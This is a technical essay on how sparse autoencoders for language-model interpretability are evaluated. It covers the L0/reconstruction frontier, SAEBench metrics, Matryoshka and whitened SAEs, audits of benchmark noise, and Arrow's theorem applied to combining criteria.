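The frontier's ranking best matches the other metrics for ReLU SAEs, which had the worst loss recovered and also did worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. So a dictionary that is far behind on the frontier probably has other problems too. But wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest scores on sparse probing with one latent, so they would be a sensible choice for detecting a property with a single latent.

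ReLU SAEs had the most absorption in SAEBench after the team improved how it trained them. In the first version, they seemed to have less absorption than newer designs, which looked like another disagreement with the frontier. The team thinks this earlier result came from the large number of latents in the original SAEs that never activated.

For the designs between these extremes, position on the frontier predicts little about the other metrics. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing SAEs often scored similarly on those metrics, although researchers introduced most of them to improve reconstruction. When the scores did differ, the design with better reconstruction sometimes did worse. Gated SAEs, for example, recovered more loss than p-annealing SAEs but consistently had more absorption.

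### Width and sparsity

Width and L0 affect the metrics in different ways:

| Metric | L0 with the best scores | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | high | better |
| Automated interpretability | low | better |
| Sparse probing | often moderate | mixed |
| Absorption | high | worse |
| SCR | often moderate | worse for most designs |
| TPP | high | worse in Gemma Scope |

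The width column is a serious problem for the necessity claim. At the same L0, a wider dictionary normally has lower error and so dominates a narrower one. But for most designs, the wider dictionary has more absorption and makes it harder to remove a bias. A researcher who discarded every dominated dictionary would throw away the narrower ones that perform better on both measures. The same trends held in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents.

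The SCR result could be partly an artefact, because 20 latents are a much smaller share of a wide dictionary than of a narrow one. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues therefore repeated the test with between 5 and 500 latents. Most designs still did worse as width increased, which suggests that wider dictionaries scatter concepts over more latents.

The L0 column supports the sufficiency claim more. The best dictionary for readable latents is sparser than the best one for editing facts, so different points on the curve suit different purposes, and dictionaries A, B and C could each be the best choice for one of them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

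But a dictionary's purpose doesn't always determine which point on the frontier is best. SCR and TPP are meant to measure nearly the same thing, yet the best SCR scores usually came from L0s between 20 and 200, while TPP and RAVEL scores were highest above an L0 of 400. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in one latent, which also happened in the toy models when L0 was too low.

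### How Matryoshka training works

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named the design after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points. In their main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the cut-offs are 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144 have to do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of cut-offs, the loss is

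$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

plus a small term that keeps latents from going permanently inactive. The encoder chooses the active latents once, with the BatchTopK rule, and each partial reconstruction uses whichever of them fall before its cut-off.

Latents early in the order contribute to all five reconstructions, so they are most useful if they represent broad, common features. Latents near the end can specialise because they contribute only to the last reconstruction.

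The toy parent and child, present on 25% and 5% of inputs, show how this discourages absorption. Take their directions to be perpendicular and of length 1, and suppose the first cut-off comes after the parent's latent and the second after the child's:

| Dictionary | Error with the first latent only | Error with both latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Absorbing | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |

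On inputs with both features, the correct dictionary's first latent reconstructs the parent but not the child, so the squared error is 1. The absorbing dictionary's first latent is inactive on these inputs, so it reconstructs neither feature and the squared error is 2.

An ordinary SAE's loss depends only on the last two columns, where the absorbing dictionary does better. Matryoshka training adds the first column to the loss. Absorption now reduces the number of active latents by 0.05 but adds 0.05 to the error, so it lowers the loss only if the penalty per active latent is greater than one unit of error. With a penalty that large, activating a latent for a single feature would raise the loss, because doing so removes only one unit of error.

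The same example shows why Matryoshka SAEs give up some reconstruction accuracy. When the first latent works alone, it can reduce its error by tilting slightly towards the child, which it would otherwise miss. With a tilt of $\theta$, the two errors add up to

$$0.4\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

This is lowest at about 7 degrees, where the full dictionary has an error of about 0.003 because the tilted latent no longer matches inputs that contain only the parent. An ordinary SAE's training objective would not favor that error. The tilt is a mild case of feature hedging, so the design reduces one mistake partly by introducing another. This helps explain why Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in Matryoshka SAEs.

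Real Matryoshka SAEs also lose accuracy because they have less opportunity to split and absorb features. Splitting and absorption save active latents, which an ordinary SAE can use to reconstruct something else. For this reason, Bussmann and colleagues write that they would have been surprised if reconstruction had not become slightly worse.

### What the extra error buys

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on toy data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where each child feature appears only with its parent. An ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE kept the parent latents active and recovered the true directions almost exactly, with slight overlaps.

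A small language model trained on children's stories showed a similar contrast. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent did so instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a specific latent for "Lily" and a general one that still responded to the name.

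On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40 and about 65,000 latents, the comparison with BatchTopK was:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Under the necessity claim, the Matryoshka dictionary would count as worse because the BatchTopK dictionary dominates it on L0 and reconstruction error. This is clearly wrong for anyone who wants one latent that reliably tracks a word's first letter. The Matryoshka dictionary is also a more practical counterexample than the hand-built dictionaries in toy models, because researchers can train and use it on a real network.

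A defender might answer that variance explained is the wrong measure of fidelity, but an output-based measure might remove BatchTopK's lead only at higher L0s, where the two designs had similar effects on the model's predictions. At low L0s, BatchTopK was also ahead on loss recovered.

Bussmann and colleagues could also move gradually between the two designs, so the lower accuracy is unlikely to be an accident of training. When they gave more weight to the full dictionary's error and less to the smaller dictionaries' errors, predictions after a short training run were about as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption and SCR got worse. Using three cut-offs instead of five had the same effect. Using ten slightly reduced absorption, but the loss-recovered and automated interpretability scores fell considerably.

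Matryoshka's success may not mean that it is better in general. Bussmann and colleagues designed it to prevent absorption, so its absorption score mainly shows that the design works as intended. Two of its four designers, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, also worked on SAEBench. On the chess and Othello tests, where the features are known, Matryoshka was no better than other designs at low L0s and slightly worse at high ones. However, Chess-GPT's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 above 150 is large relative to the size of the space.

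*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear across training runs or sparsity levels. Someone who needs both low absorption and stable features would therefore have to test for stability separately.

### In what sense is the frontier necessary?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. It is easy to accept that the frontier is not sufficient, since designs with similar frontier scores can differ a great deal in absorption. But "necessary" could mean several things here.

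If the claim means that a good SAE has to be on the frontier, the team's own results contradict it. Matryoshka SAEs are behind BatchTopK and TopK SAEs at low L0s, yet the team's web page says that a large Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50 to 150 may perform well on a range of tasks. McDougall and colleagues also chose Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2. Neither group rejects an SAE for being slightly behind the frontier.

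More plausibly, a good SAE needs reasonable accuracy. An SAE that explained 10% of the variance would miss most of what the layer contains, however neatly its latents matched concepts. But this is a minimum standard rather than a dominance test, so a dictionary could meet it without having the lowest available error. Matryoshka's 70% could meet it as well as BatchTopK's 72%.

The remark could also be advice about what researchers should report, and this seems closest to what Karvonen, Rager and colleagues intend. Many scores rise or fall with L0, so a new method might appear better only because its SAEs are more or less sparse than the others. They recommend training each method at several L0s between 20 and 200 and comparing the whole curve for each metric. This keeps L0 as one axis but replaces reconstruction error with whichever metric the researcher cares about, so a method can be on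 the frontier for SCR but not for loss recovered.

### Whitening the activations

A similar conflict appears without the special training objective of Matryoshka SAEs. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) found it in ordinary SAEs after changing only how the data is fed to them.

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and many of their numbers rise and fall together. Whitening removes both patterns. The researcher subtracts the average activation $\mu$, rotates the result so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

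$$z = D^{-1/2} E^{\top}(x - \mu).$$

The columns of $E$ are the principal directions of variation, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variance along each one. The SAE learns its latents from $z$, and the researcher then reverses the transformation, so the reconstruction error is still measured against the original activations.

A small simulation shows why this might help. Sarawatula and Klindt mixed two known features in two-dimensional data and tried about a million pairs of directions as possible dictionaries. The pairs that described the original data most sparsely were not the true features, but after whitening, the sparsest pairs aligned with them. They measured sparsity by the sum of the latents' values instead of by L0, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the frontier. It does show that the scale of the coordinates can affect how well sparsity identifies features.

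They then trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with and without whitening. Averaged over the two models and several widths and sparsity settings, the scores were:

| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
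| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made reconstruction worse in both the ReLU and TopK designs and improved sparse probing by more than five percentage points. For ReLU, SCR and TPP also rose significantly. For TopK, the small changes in SCR and TPP could easily be due to chance.

The TopK results are the better test of the frontier because the whitened and ordinary SAEs have the same target L0. On average, the ordinary SAEs reconstruct better and are no less sparse, but the whitened ones are better at detecting a concept with one latent. The ReLU SAEs are instead compared at the same sparsity penalty, which can produce a different L0 on whitened data. SCR and TPP both vary with L0, so some of the gain may come from a change in sparsity.

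The paper reports that whitening raises the TPP score of ReLU SAEs by 372%, but that score starts near zero, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still score lower than ordinary TopK SAEs on both TPP and SCR. Switching from ReLU to TopK improves those two scores more than whitening does, and it also improves reconstruction.

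## How much of the disagreement between metrics is real?

Two metrics can rank the same dictionaries differently because the dictionaries have different strengths, or because one metric is noisy or measures something other than what its name suggests. Only the first kind of disagreement is evidence against using the frontier as a test. If Matryoshka SAEs do well on SCR only because SCR is unreliable, their SCR scores don't justify their higher reconstruction error.

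In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, checked six of its tests: sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin assumes that a good test gives the same SAE nearly the same score every time, gives higher scores as an SAE trains, tells different SAEs apart, and agrees with the truth where researchers know it.

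### Running the same test five times

Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any difference between a test's five scores was noise. The seed affects choices such as which latents a language model has to describe.

| Test | Standard deviation | Average score | Deviation as a share of the average | Minimum reliable difference |
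|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.001 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.010 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |

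"Top-50" means removing the 50 latents most relevant to a concept. Expressing the standard deviation as a percentage of the average can mislead when the average is close to zero. TPP top-10 and TPP top-500 have the same standard deviation, but for top-10 it is 39% of the average because that average is much smaller.

The last column is more useful for comparing two SAEs. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, so the usual 95% multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78, and the minimum reliable difference is

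$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than this less than 5% of the time. For TPP top-50 the threshold is 0.083, nearly as large as the average score, so one run of the test on each SAE tells us very little. Averaging three runs per SAE lowers the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.27. (Chanin gives 1.6, which doesn't follow from the formula in the paper.)

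RAVEL's score has a standard deviation of only 0.001 across runs, but the cause and isolation scores that it averages have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If those two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. So they must move in opposite directions, with some runs producing more forceful edits and others cleaner ones.

The thresholds cover only the noise in the test. Someone comparing two training methods also has to allow for differences between SAEs trained the same way. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with random baselines, the scores of fully trained BatchTopK SAEs had standard deviations across three seeds of 0.049 on RAVEL and 0.026 on sparse probing. Both are well above Chanin's figures for rerunning the test.

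### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with L0s of 50 and 100. Each was trained on 1.5 billion tokens and tested at 28 points during training. Sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and the overall RAVEL score rose. TPP rose when the test removed up to 10 latents, but TPP and SCR both fell for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more. Taken at face value, these declines would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

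At top-10, SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but not for the Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin counts this as another failure of the metric. It could also be a real effect, since ordinary SAEs may absorb and split more concepts as they train, and Matryoshka training is designed to prevent that. This explanation is less convincing at top-500, where scores fell for both designs even though 500 latents should be plenty to capture one concept.

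### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, with three seeds per version. For each metric, Chanin split the variation in scores into three parts: differences between versions, differences between seeds of the same version, and fluctuations between checkpoints of the same run. The share that reflects the versions themselves is

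$$\frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}.$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20: the fraction of latents that ever activate, three measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one latent and with five, and RAVEL. Seven slightly overstates the number of distinct metrics, because explained variance is squared error on another scale. SCR top-10 and TPP top-10 had shares of about 0.09 and 0.10.

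For nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR top-10 and ordinary sparse probing with one latent, each of the three seeds had a different winner. Picking winners at random would produce three different ones 38% of the time, so nine is no more than we would expect by chance. But a researcher who had trained only one seed would have seen a clear winner and might have published that result.

A low share doesn't prove that a metric is bad. The four versions may be equally good at separating concepts, in which case a perfect metric would not tell them apart either.

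Chanin also measured how well the metrics agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two metrics rank the SAEs in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. Chanin left out metrics whose scores varied less between SAEs than between checkpoints. The average correlation among the rest was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and 0.08 for the four similar SAEs. Among the similar SAEs, even the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents was −0.4.

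Noise could produce an average correlation of 0.08 even if the metrics measured the same quality, so the figure doesn't establish that SAE quality has many independent dimensions. If two metrics measure exactly the same quality, but only 10% of the variation in each is signal and their noise is independent, their correlation will be about 0.1. Both averages come from just four SAEs, and they include several versions of the same tests, which probably inflates the agreement. The average of 0.44 for very different SAEs suggests that the metrics measure something in common, but it leaves room for real disagreement.

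### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

A steady metric can still measure the wrong thing. To check for that, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality, and used synthetic data built for this purpose in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

The data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so they have to overlap. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. About two-thirds of the features form trees, in which a child can appear only with its parent and never with its siblings. Some features are much more common than others, and an average activation contains 34 features. The standard test uses SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on the theory that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the network has features.

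Two scores measure how well an SAE's latents match the true features. The first, MCC, is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features after they are paired one to one, so it measures whether the directions are right. The second, used in the chess and Othello tests, is the F1 of each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best, so it measures whether latents are active at the right times.

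Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what remains of the activation, had the best reconstruction but poor feature scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance while their feature scores got worse. These SAEs seem to have lowered their error by using accidental overlaps between features.

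This is direct evidence that the frontier can favor the wrong design. It doesn't depend on SCR or TPP, but it does depend on how the data were built. The trees are the structure that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to handle. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, where features were independent, Matryoshka did no better than most designs and worse than TopK. Reconstruction and feature recovery agreed in their run of SynthSAEBench, perhaps because Matryoshka SAEs tend to have many inactive latents at a low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted the training to reduce this problem.

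The best design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels reached 0.97.

### Checking the tests against the truth

For the audit, Chanin used 35 SAEs trained on this data, covering five designs at seven L0s, and built synthetic versions of three tests. A probing task might ask whether feature 1,347 is present, for example. Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither could take part. The rank correlations with the two true scores were:

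| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR top-10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP top-500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

The probing rows cover tasks about a single feature that is common enough for the SAE to represent. Sparse probing is a fairly good measure of whether an SAE has learned the right directions, but not of whether its latents fire at the right times. Its scores also saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

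TPP top-10 had no relationship with MCC. The correlation was somewhat higher, at +0.42, on tasks about features so rare that the SAE had no latents for them, which is the opposite of what a good test should show.

Chanin tested SCR top-10, which does fairly well in the table, on a perfect dictionary with the 4,096 most common true features as its directions and their exact values as its latents. This dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that the test removes a fixed number of latents. If a single latent holds all of an unwanted concept, removing ten also removes nine others that the classifier may need. A worse SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents would lose less. That would also explain why better SAEs did worse as the number of latents removed rose to 500.

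Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP altogether. The case for this is strong when many latents are removed, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues had already noticed that the differences between designs were consistent from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500. The case is less clear for SCR at the 20 latents they used in their main results, where its correlation with MCC was still positive.

The results also vary with the synthetic data. On three variants, with more common features, rarer features or more variable strengths, the correlation between SCR top-10 and MCC ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. Each variant had only five trained SAEs and one seed, so some of that range is probably chance. For TPP top-10, the correlation was 0.65 to 0.77 on the variants when Chanin included the perfect dictionary and some deliberately damaged SAEs, compared with 0.18 on the main data. Its poor result on the main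 data may therefore be partly specific to that synthetic model, but its noise on real SAEs would still make it hard to use.

For one of the damaged SAEs, Chanin took a working Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but pointed in another latent's direction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability gave nearly identical scores, because they depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. So a dictionary whose directions are all wrong can still do well on sae-probes, the most reliable test in the audit, though its reconstruction error would reveal the problem.

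### The steadiest measure

Squared error separated SAEs more cleanly than any other metric in the audit. For the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between SAEs by the fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Squared error also ranked the four similar Matryoshka versions in the same order for all three seeds.

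Precision alone doesn't justify giving one metric more weight than several vaguer ones. The number of latents in a dictionary is even steadier than its squared error, but nobody would judge a dictionary by that number alone. The comparison also favors squared error because training directly reduces it, so it improves smoothly as training goes on. Matching Pursuit SAEs had low error that was perfectly repeatable, yet their features were poor. For the same reason, the low noise in squared error doesn't weaken the toy cases in which a wrong dictionary beats the correct one at a low L0.

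### SAEBench without SCR and TPP

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five metrics, including SCR and TPP, but trailed TopK and BatchTopK on the frontier. Noise in the test is unlikely to explain the whole SCR result. Chanin measured a score of 0.26 for SCR top-20, where the minimum reliable difference is about 0.03. A 30–40% lead on a score like that would be 0.08 or more. It is less clear what a high SCR score means. If we set SCR and TPP aside, the metrics that still disagree with the frontier are absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

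**Absorption** is the strongest of these. Chanin did not audit it, because it is meant to detect one particular fault, not to measure overall quality, so we have no estimate of its noise. But Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK's absorption rate was about ten times Matryoshka's, and they found the same contrast in a toy model with known features.

The metric covers only the first letters of words. SAEBench's version also counts contributions from other latents, however small, so some of the measured absorption could be coincidence. That might matter for small differences, such as the one between Gated and p-annealing SAEs, but it could hardly produce a tenfold gap.

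Matryoshka's lead on RAVEL also survives, but it is harder to interpret. The test has low noise, its scores rise with training, and it was one of the few to separate similar SAEs. It is also the only one of the three remaining tests that changes the network's activations and measures the effect on the network's behavior. However, nobody has checked it against known features, and Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with nearly random directions scored as well on it as trained ones. At a later layer of Gemma, their trained and partly random SAEs all scored between 0.49 and 0.52. SAEBench's version covers only six facts about cities and Nobel laureates. A lead on RAVEL is therefore a good reason to choose a dictionary for editing facts, but weak evidence that its latents match the network's own features.

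The **sparse probing** result is the weakest. SAEBench used the older version of the test, on which two scores must differ by about 0.035 for a single comparison to be reliable. That is a large gap for scores this close together, and the project page puts Matryoshka only near the top. The same caution applies to the high scores of wide ReLU SAEs at large L0s. These results may still be right, because comparing whole curves is more reliable than comparing two scores. Matryoshka's high feature scores on SynthSAEBench also make its probing result more believable. Rerunning the comparison with sae-probes would be a better test.

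The results of the whitening experiments are more reliable on this metric. Their average gain of about 0.055 over several pairs of SAEs exceeds the minimum reliable difference for a single pair. The accompanying gains in SCR and TPP no longer add much evidence.

Excluding SCR and TPP also weakens the case that closely related tests favor different L0s, since the disagreement between those two was the clearest example. Automated interpretability scores are still highest for very sparse SAEs, while RAVEL scores are highest for less sparse ones, which gives some support to the idea that different points on the frontier suit different purposes.

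The finding that wider dictionaries often dominate narrower ones and yet do worse on other tests now rests mainly on absorption.

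## Can several criteria be combined into one test of legitimacy?

Some of the disagreement between metrics remains after checking for noise, so a dictionary with worse L0 and reconstruction error can still do better on another metric. A defender of the frontier might respond by adding the other metrics as axes, merging them into one score, or counting only the metrics that matter for a given task.

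### A frontier over every metric

More criteria can be added as axes without changing the definition of dominance. But when there are many criteria, including absorption and fact editing as well as sparsity and reconstruction, one dictionary hardly ever dominates another.

Suppose $d$ criteria each rank $n$ dictionaries without ties, and the rankings have nothing to do with one another. Let $E(n,d)$ be the expected number of dictionaries that no other dominates. A single criterion has one winner, so $E(n,1) = 1$. For more criteria,

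$$E(n,d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{E(i,d-1)}{i}.$$

The formula can be derived by ranking the dictionaries from best to worst on the last criterion. No dictionary ranked below the one in place $i$ can dominate it, because it is better than all of them on this criterion. It is therefore on the frontier if no dictionary ranked above it is better on all the other criteria. Of the first $i$ dictionaries, we expect $E(i,d-1)$ to be non-dominated on the other criteria. The one in place $i$ is as likely as any to be among them, so its chance of being on the frontier is $E(i,d-1)/i$. Adding up these chances gives the formula. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) proves an equivalent result for random points that arrive one at a time, with the order of arrival as the extra criterion.

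With two criteria, the sum is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. For 200 dictionaries, about the size of the SAEBench collection, the formula gives:

| Criteria | Expected number on the frontier |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 39 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 8 | 150 |

SAEBench has eight metrics, and counting L0 as a ninth criterion raises the number of dictionaries on the frontier to 168 out of 200. With two unrelated criteria, one dictionary beats another on both a quarter of the time, so on average about 50 of the other 199 dominate any given dictionary. With eight unrelated criteria, the chance of beating another dictionary on all of them is 1 in 256, so on average less than one of the others dominates it. The share on the frontier falls only slowly as the collection grows. With 2,000 dictionaries and eight criteria, about 890 would still be on the frontier.

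Real metrics are related, which changes these numbers. If all eight metrics ranked the dictionaries in the same order, only one dictionary would be on the frontier. If the metrics formed three groups, with identical rankings within each group and unrelated rankings between groups, 18 dictionaries would be on it. Conflicting criteria leave more dictionaries on the frontier. If a lower L0 always meant a higher error, all 200 would be on the two-axis frontier. The eight GPT-2 dictionaries show some of this effect, since four are on the two-axis frontier, compared with an average of 2.7 if the rankings were unrelated.

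Noise also adds dictionaries to the frontier. If a researcher adds a random third metric to two unrelated criteria, the expected number of dictionaries on the frontier rises from 6 to 18, and the 12 additions are there by chance. A worthless metric therefore admits more dictionaries than a good one that correlates strongly with the others. Chanin found that the metrics correlate weakly among similar SAEs, so a defender who wants many axes should drop the unreliable ones first. Even then, a frontier with five or six fairly independent axes would reject too few dictionaries to be a useful test.

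### One overall score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues advise against combining the metrics into a single score to rank every dictionary. Users care about different things, and the metrics differ in scale and noise, so any weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs.

The comparison of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs shows that a combined score can depend on how each metric is scaled. BatchTopK explained 72% of the variance and had an absorption rate of 0.49, while Matryoshka explained 70% and had a rate of 0.05. If the score is variance explained plus one minus the absorption rate, Matryoshka scores 1.65 and BatchTopK scores 1.23. BatchTopK would score higher only if variance explained had more than 22 times the weight of absorption. But if each metric were first rescaled so that the worse SAE gets 0 and the better one gets 1, then with equal weights the two SAEs would tie.

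Adding up ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of scale, but it makes the choice between two dictionaries depend on which others are included, even ones nobody would choose. Suppose dictionary A has an L0 of 20 and leaves 0.30 of the variance unexplained, while B has an L0 of 50 and leaves 0.20 unexplained. Each ranks first on one criterion and second on the other, so they tie. If the researcher adds dictionary D (60 and 0.25), A ranks first and third, for a total of 4, and B ranks second and first, for a total of 3. The lowest total wins, so B is chosen. If the researcher adds G (30 and 0.35) instead, A has a total of 3 and B has a total of 4, so A is chosen. Nobody would choose D or G, since B dominates D and A dominates G.

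### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings has some defect of this sort. Arrow was thinking about voters. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to scientific theories by treating each criterion as a voter. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no unique algorithm says how to weigh these against one another. For dictionaries, Arrow's conditions on a method are:

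- **Unrestricted domain:** it gives an overall ranking however the criteria rank the dictionaries.
- **Weak Pareto:** if one dictionary beats another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two dictionaries depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no criterion gets its way every time it prefers one dictionary to another.

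With three or more dictionaries, no method meets all four conditions. Adding up each dictionary's ranks violates independence. Deciding each pair by a majority of criteria can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no overall ranking. Ranking by error and using L0 only to break ties makes error a dictator, and an exact copy of the activations always wins. If L0 is the dictator, the dictionary with no active latents wins.

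Kuhn thought there were too many acceptable algorithms, whereas Arrow's theorem implies that there are none, at least for methods that use only rankings.

Weak Pareto is almost the same as dominance, except that it applies only when one dictionary is strictly better on every criterion, while dominance allows ties on some. Okasha calls the condition undeniable, and hardly anyone in this debate disputes it. So if L0 and error were the only criteria, D would have to rank below B. The necessity claim therefore depends on whether its list of criteria is right. Even if the list is right, weak Pareto implies only that D ranks below B, not that D is no perspective at all.

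Any particular list of criteria is hard to justify. Stegenga (2015), in a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that elections have a principled way to determine who votes, whereas philosophers have proposed many different lists of theoretical virtues. A vague virtue such as simplicity can also be made precise in several ways. For dictionaries, it could mean a low L0, a small width or a short message. Similarly, probing with one latent and with ten could count as one criterion or two. Stegenga notes that the impossibility result holds however we count the criteria. Dominance is more sensitive to the count, because each added criterion can put a rejected dictionary back on the frontier.

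### Measuring more than order

Rankings leave out how much better one option is than another. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result no longer holds if a method can use these amounts and compare them across voters. Okasha argues that some scientific methods already do this. Bayesians multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. The Akaike criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models, takes the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters.

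Dictionaries seem well suited to this approach, since L0 and unexplained variance are both numbers with a natural zero, so we can say that B has 150% more active latents than A and a third less error. One rule is to multiply the two numbers and choose the dictionary with the lowest product. The products are 6 for A, 10 for B and 15 for C, so A is chosen. If we cube the error first, the products are 0.54, 0.40 and 0.34, so C is chosen. Both rules satisfy the numerical versions of Arrow's conditions, but both also give a perfect score of zero to the dictionary with no active latents.

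So richer measurement leads back to Kuhn's problem of too many algorithms, as Okasha acknowledges. A further argument might single out one rule, and statisticians have arguments for Akaike's. The usual training loss for SAEs has the same form as Akaike's criterion, but researchers choose $\lambda$, the weight on sparsity relative to reconstruction error, to get the sparsity they want.

Stegenga doubts that richer measurement is often available. Statisticians can count the parameters in a model of some data, but biologists in the 1940s had nothing to count when they asked whether genes were made of protein or DNA. The measures that do exist can be matters of convention, since a researcher could sum the fourth powers of the errors instead of their squares. Stegenga also argues that two criteria on different scales cannot be compared.

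*On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha 2015) agrees that the escape works only in some cases but rejects the last point. It argues that if two criteria each have a natural zero and no negative values, percentage changes in them can be compared, which is enough to avoid the impossibility. Okasha seems right about this, and L0 and error are a clear example. Stegenga's point about convention is harder to answer, because measuring error with fourth powers instead of squares would penalise rare large errors more heavily and could easily change which dictionary ranks first.

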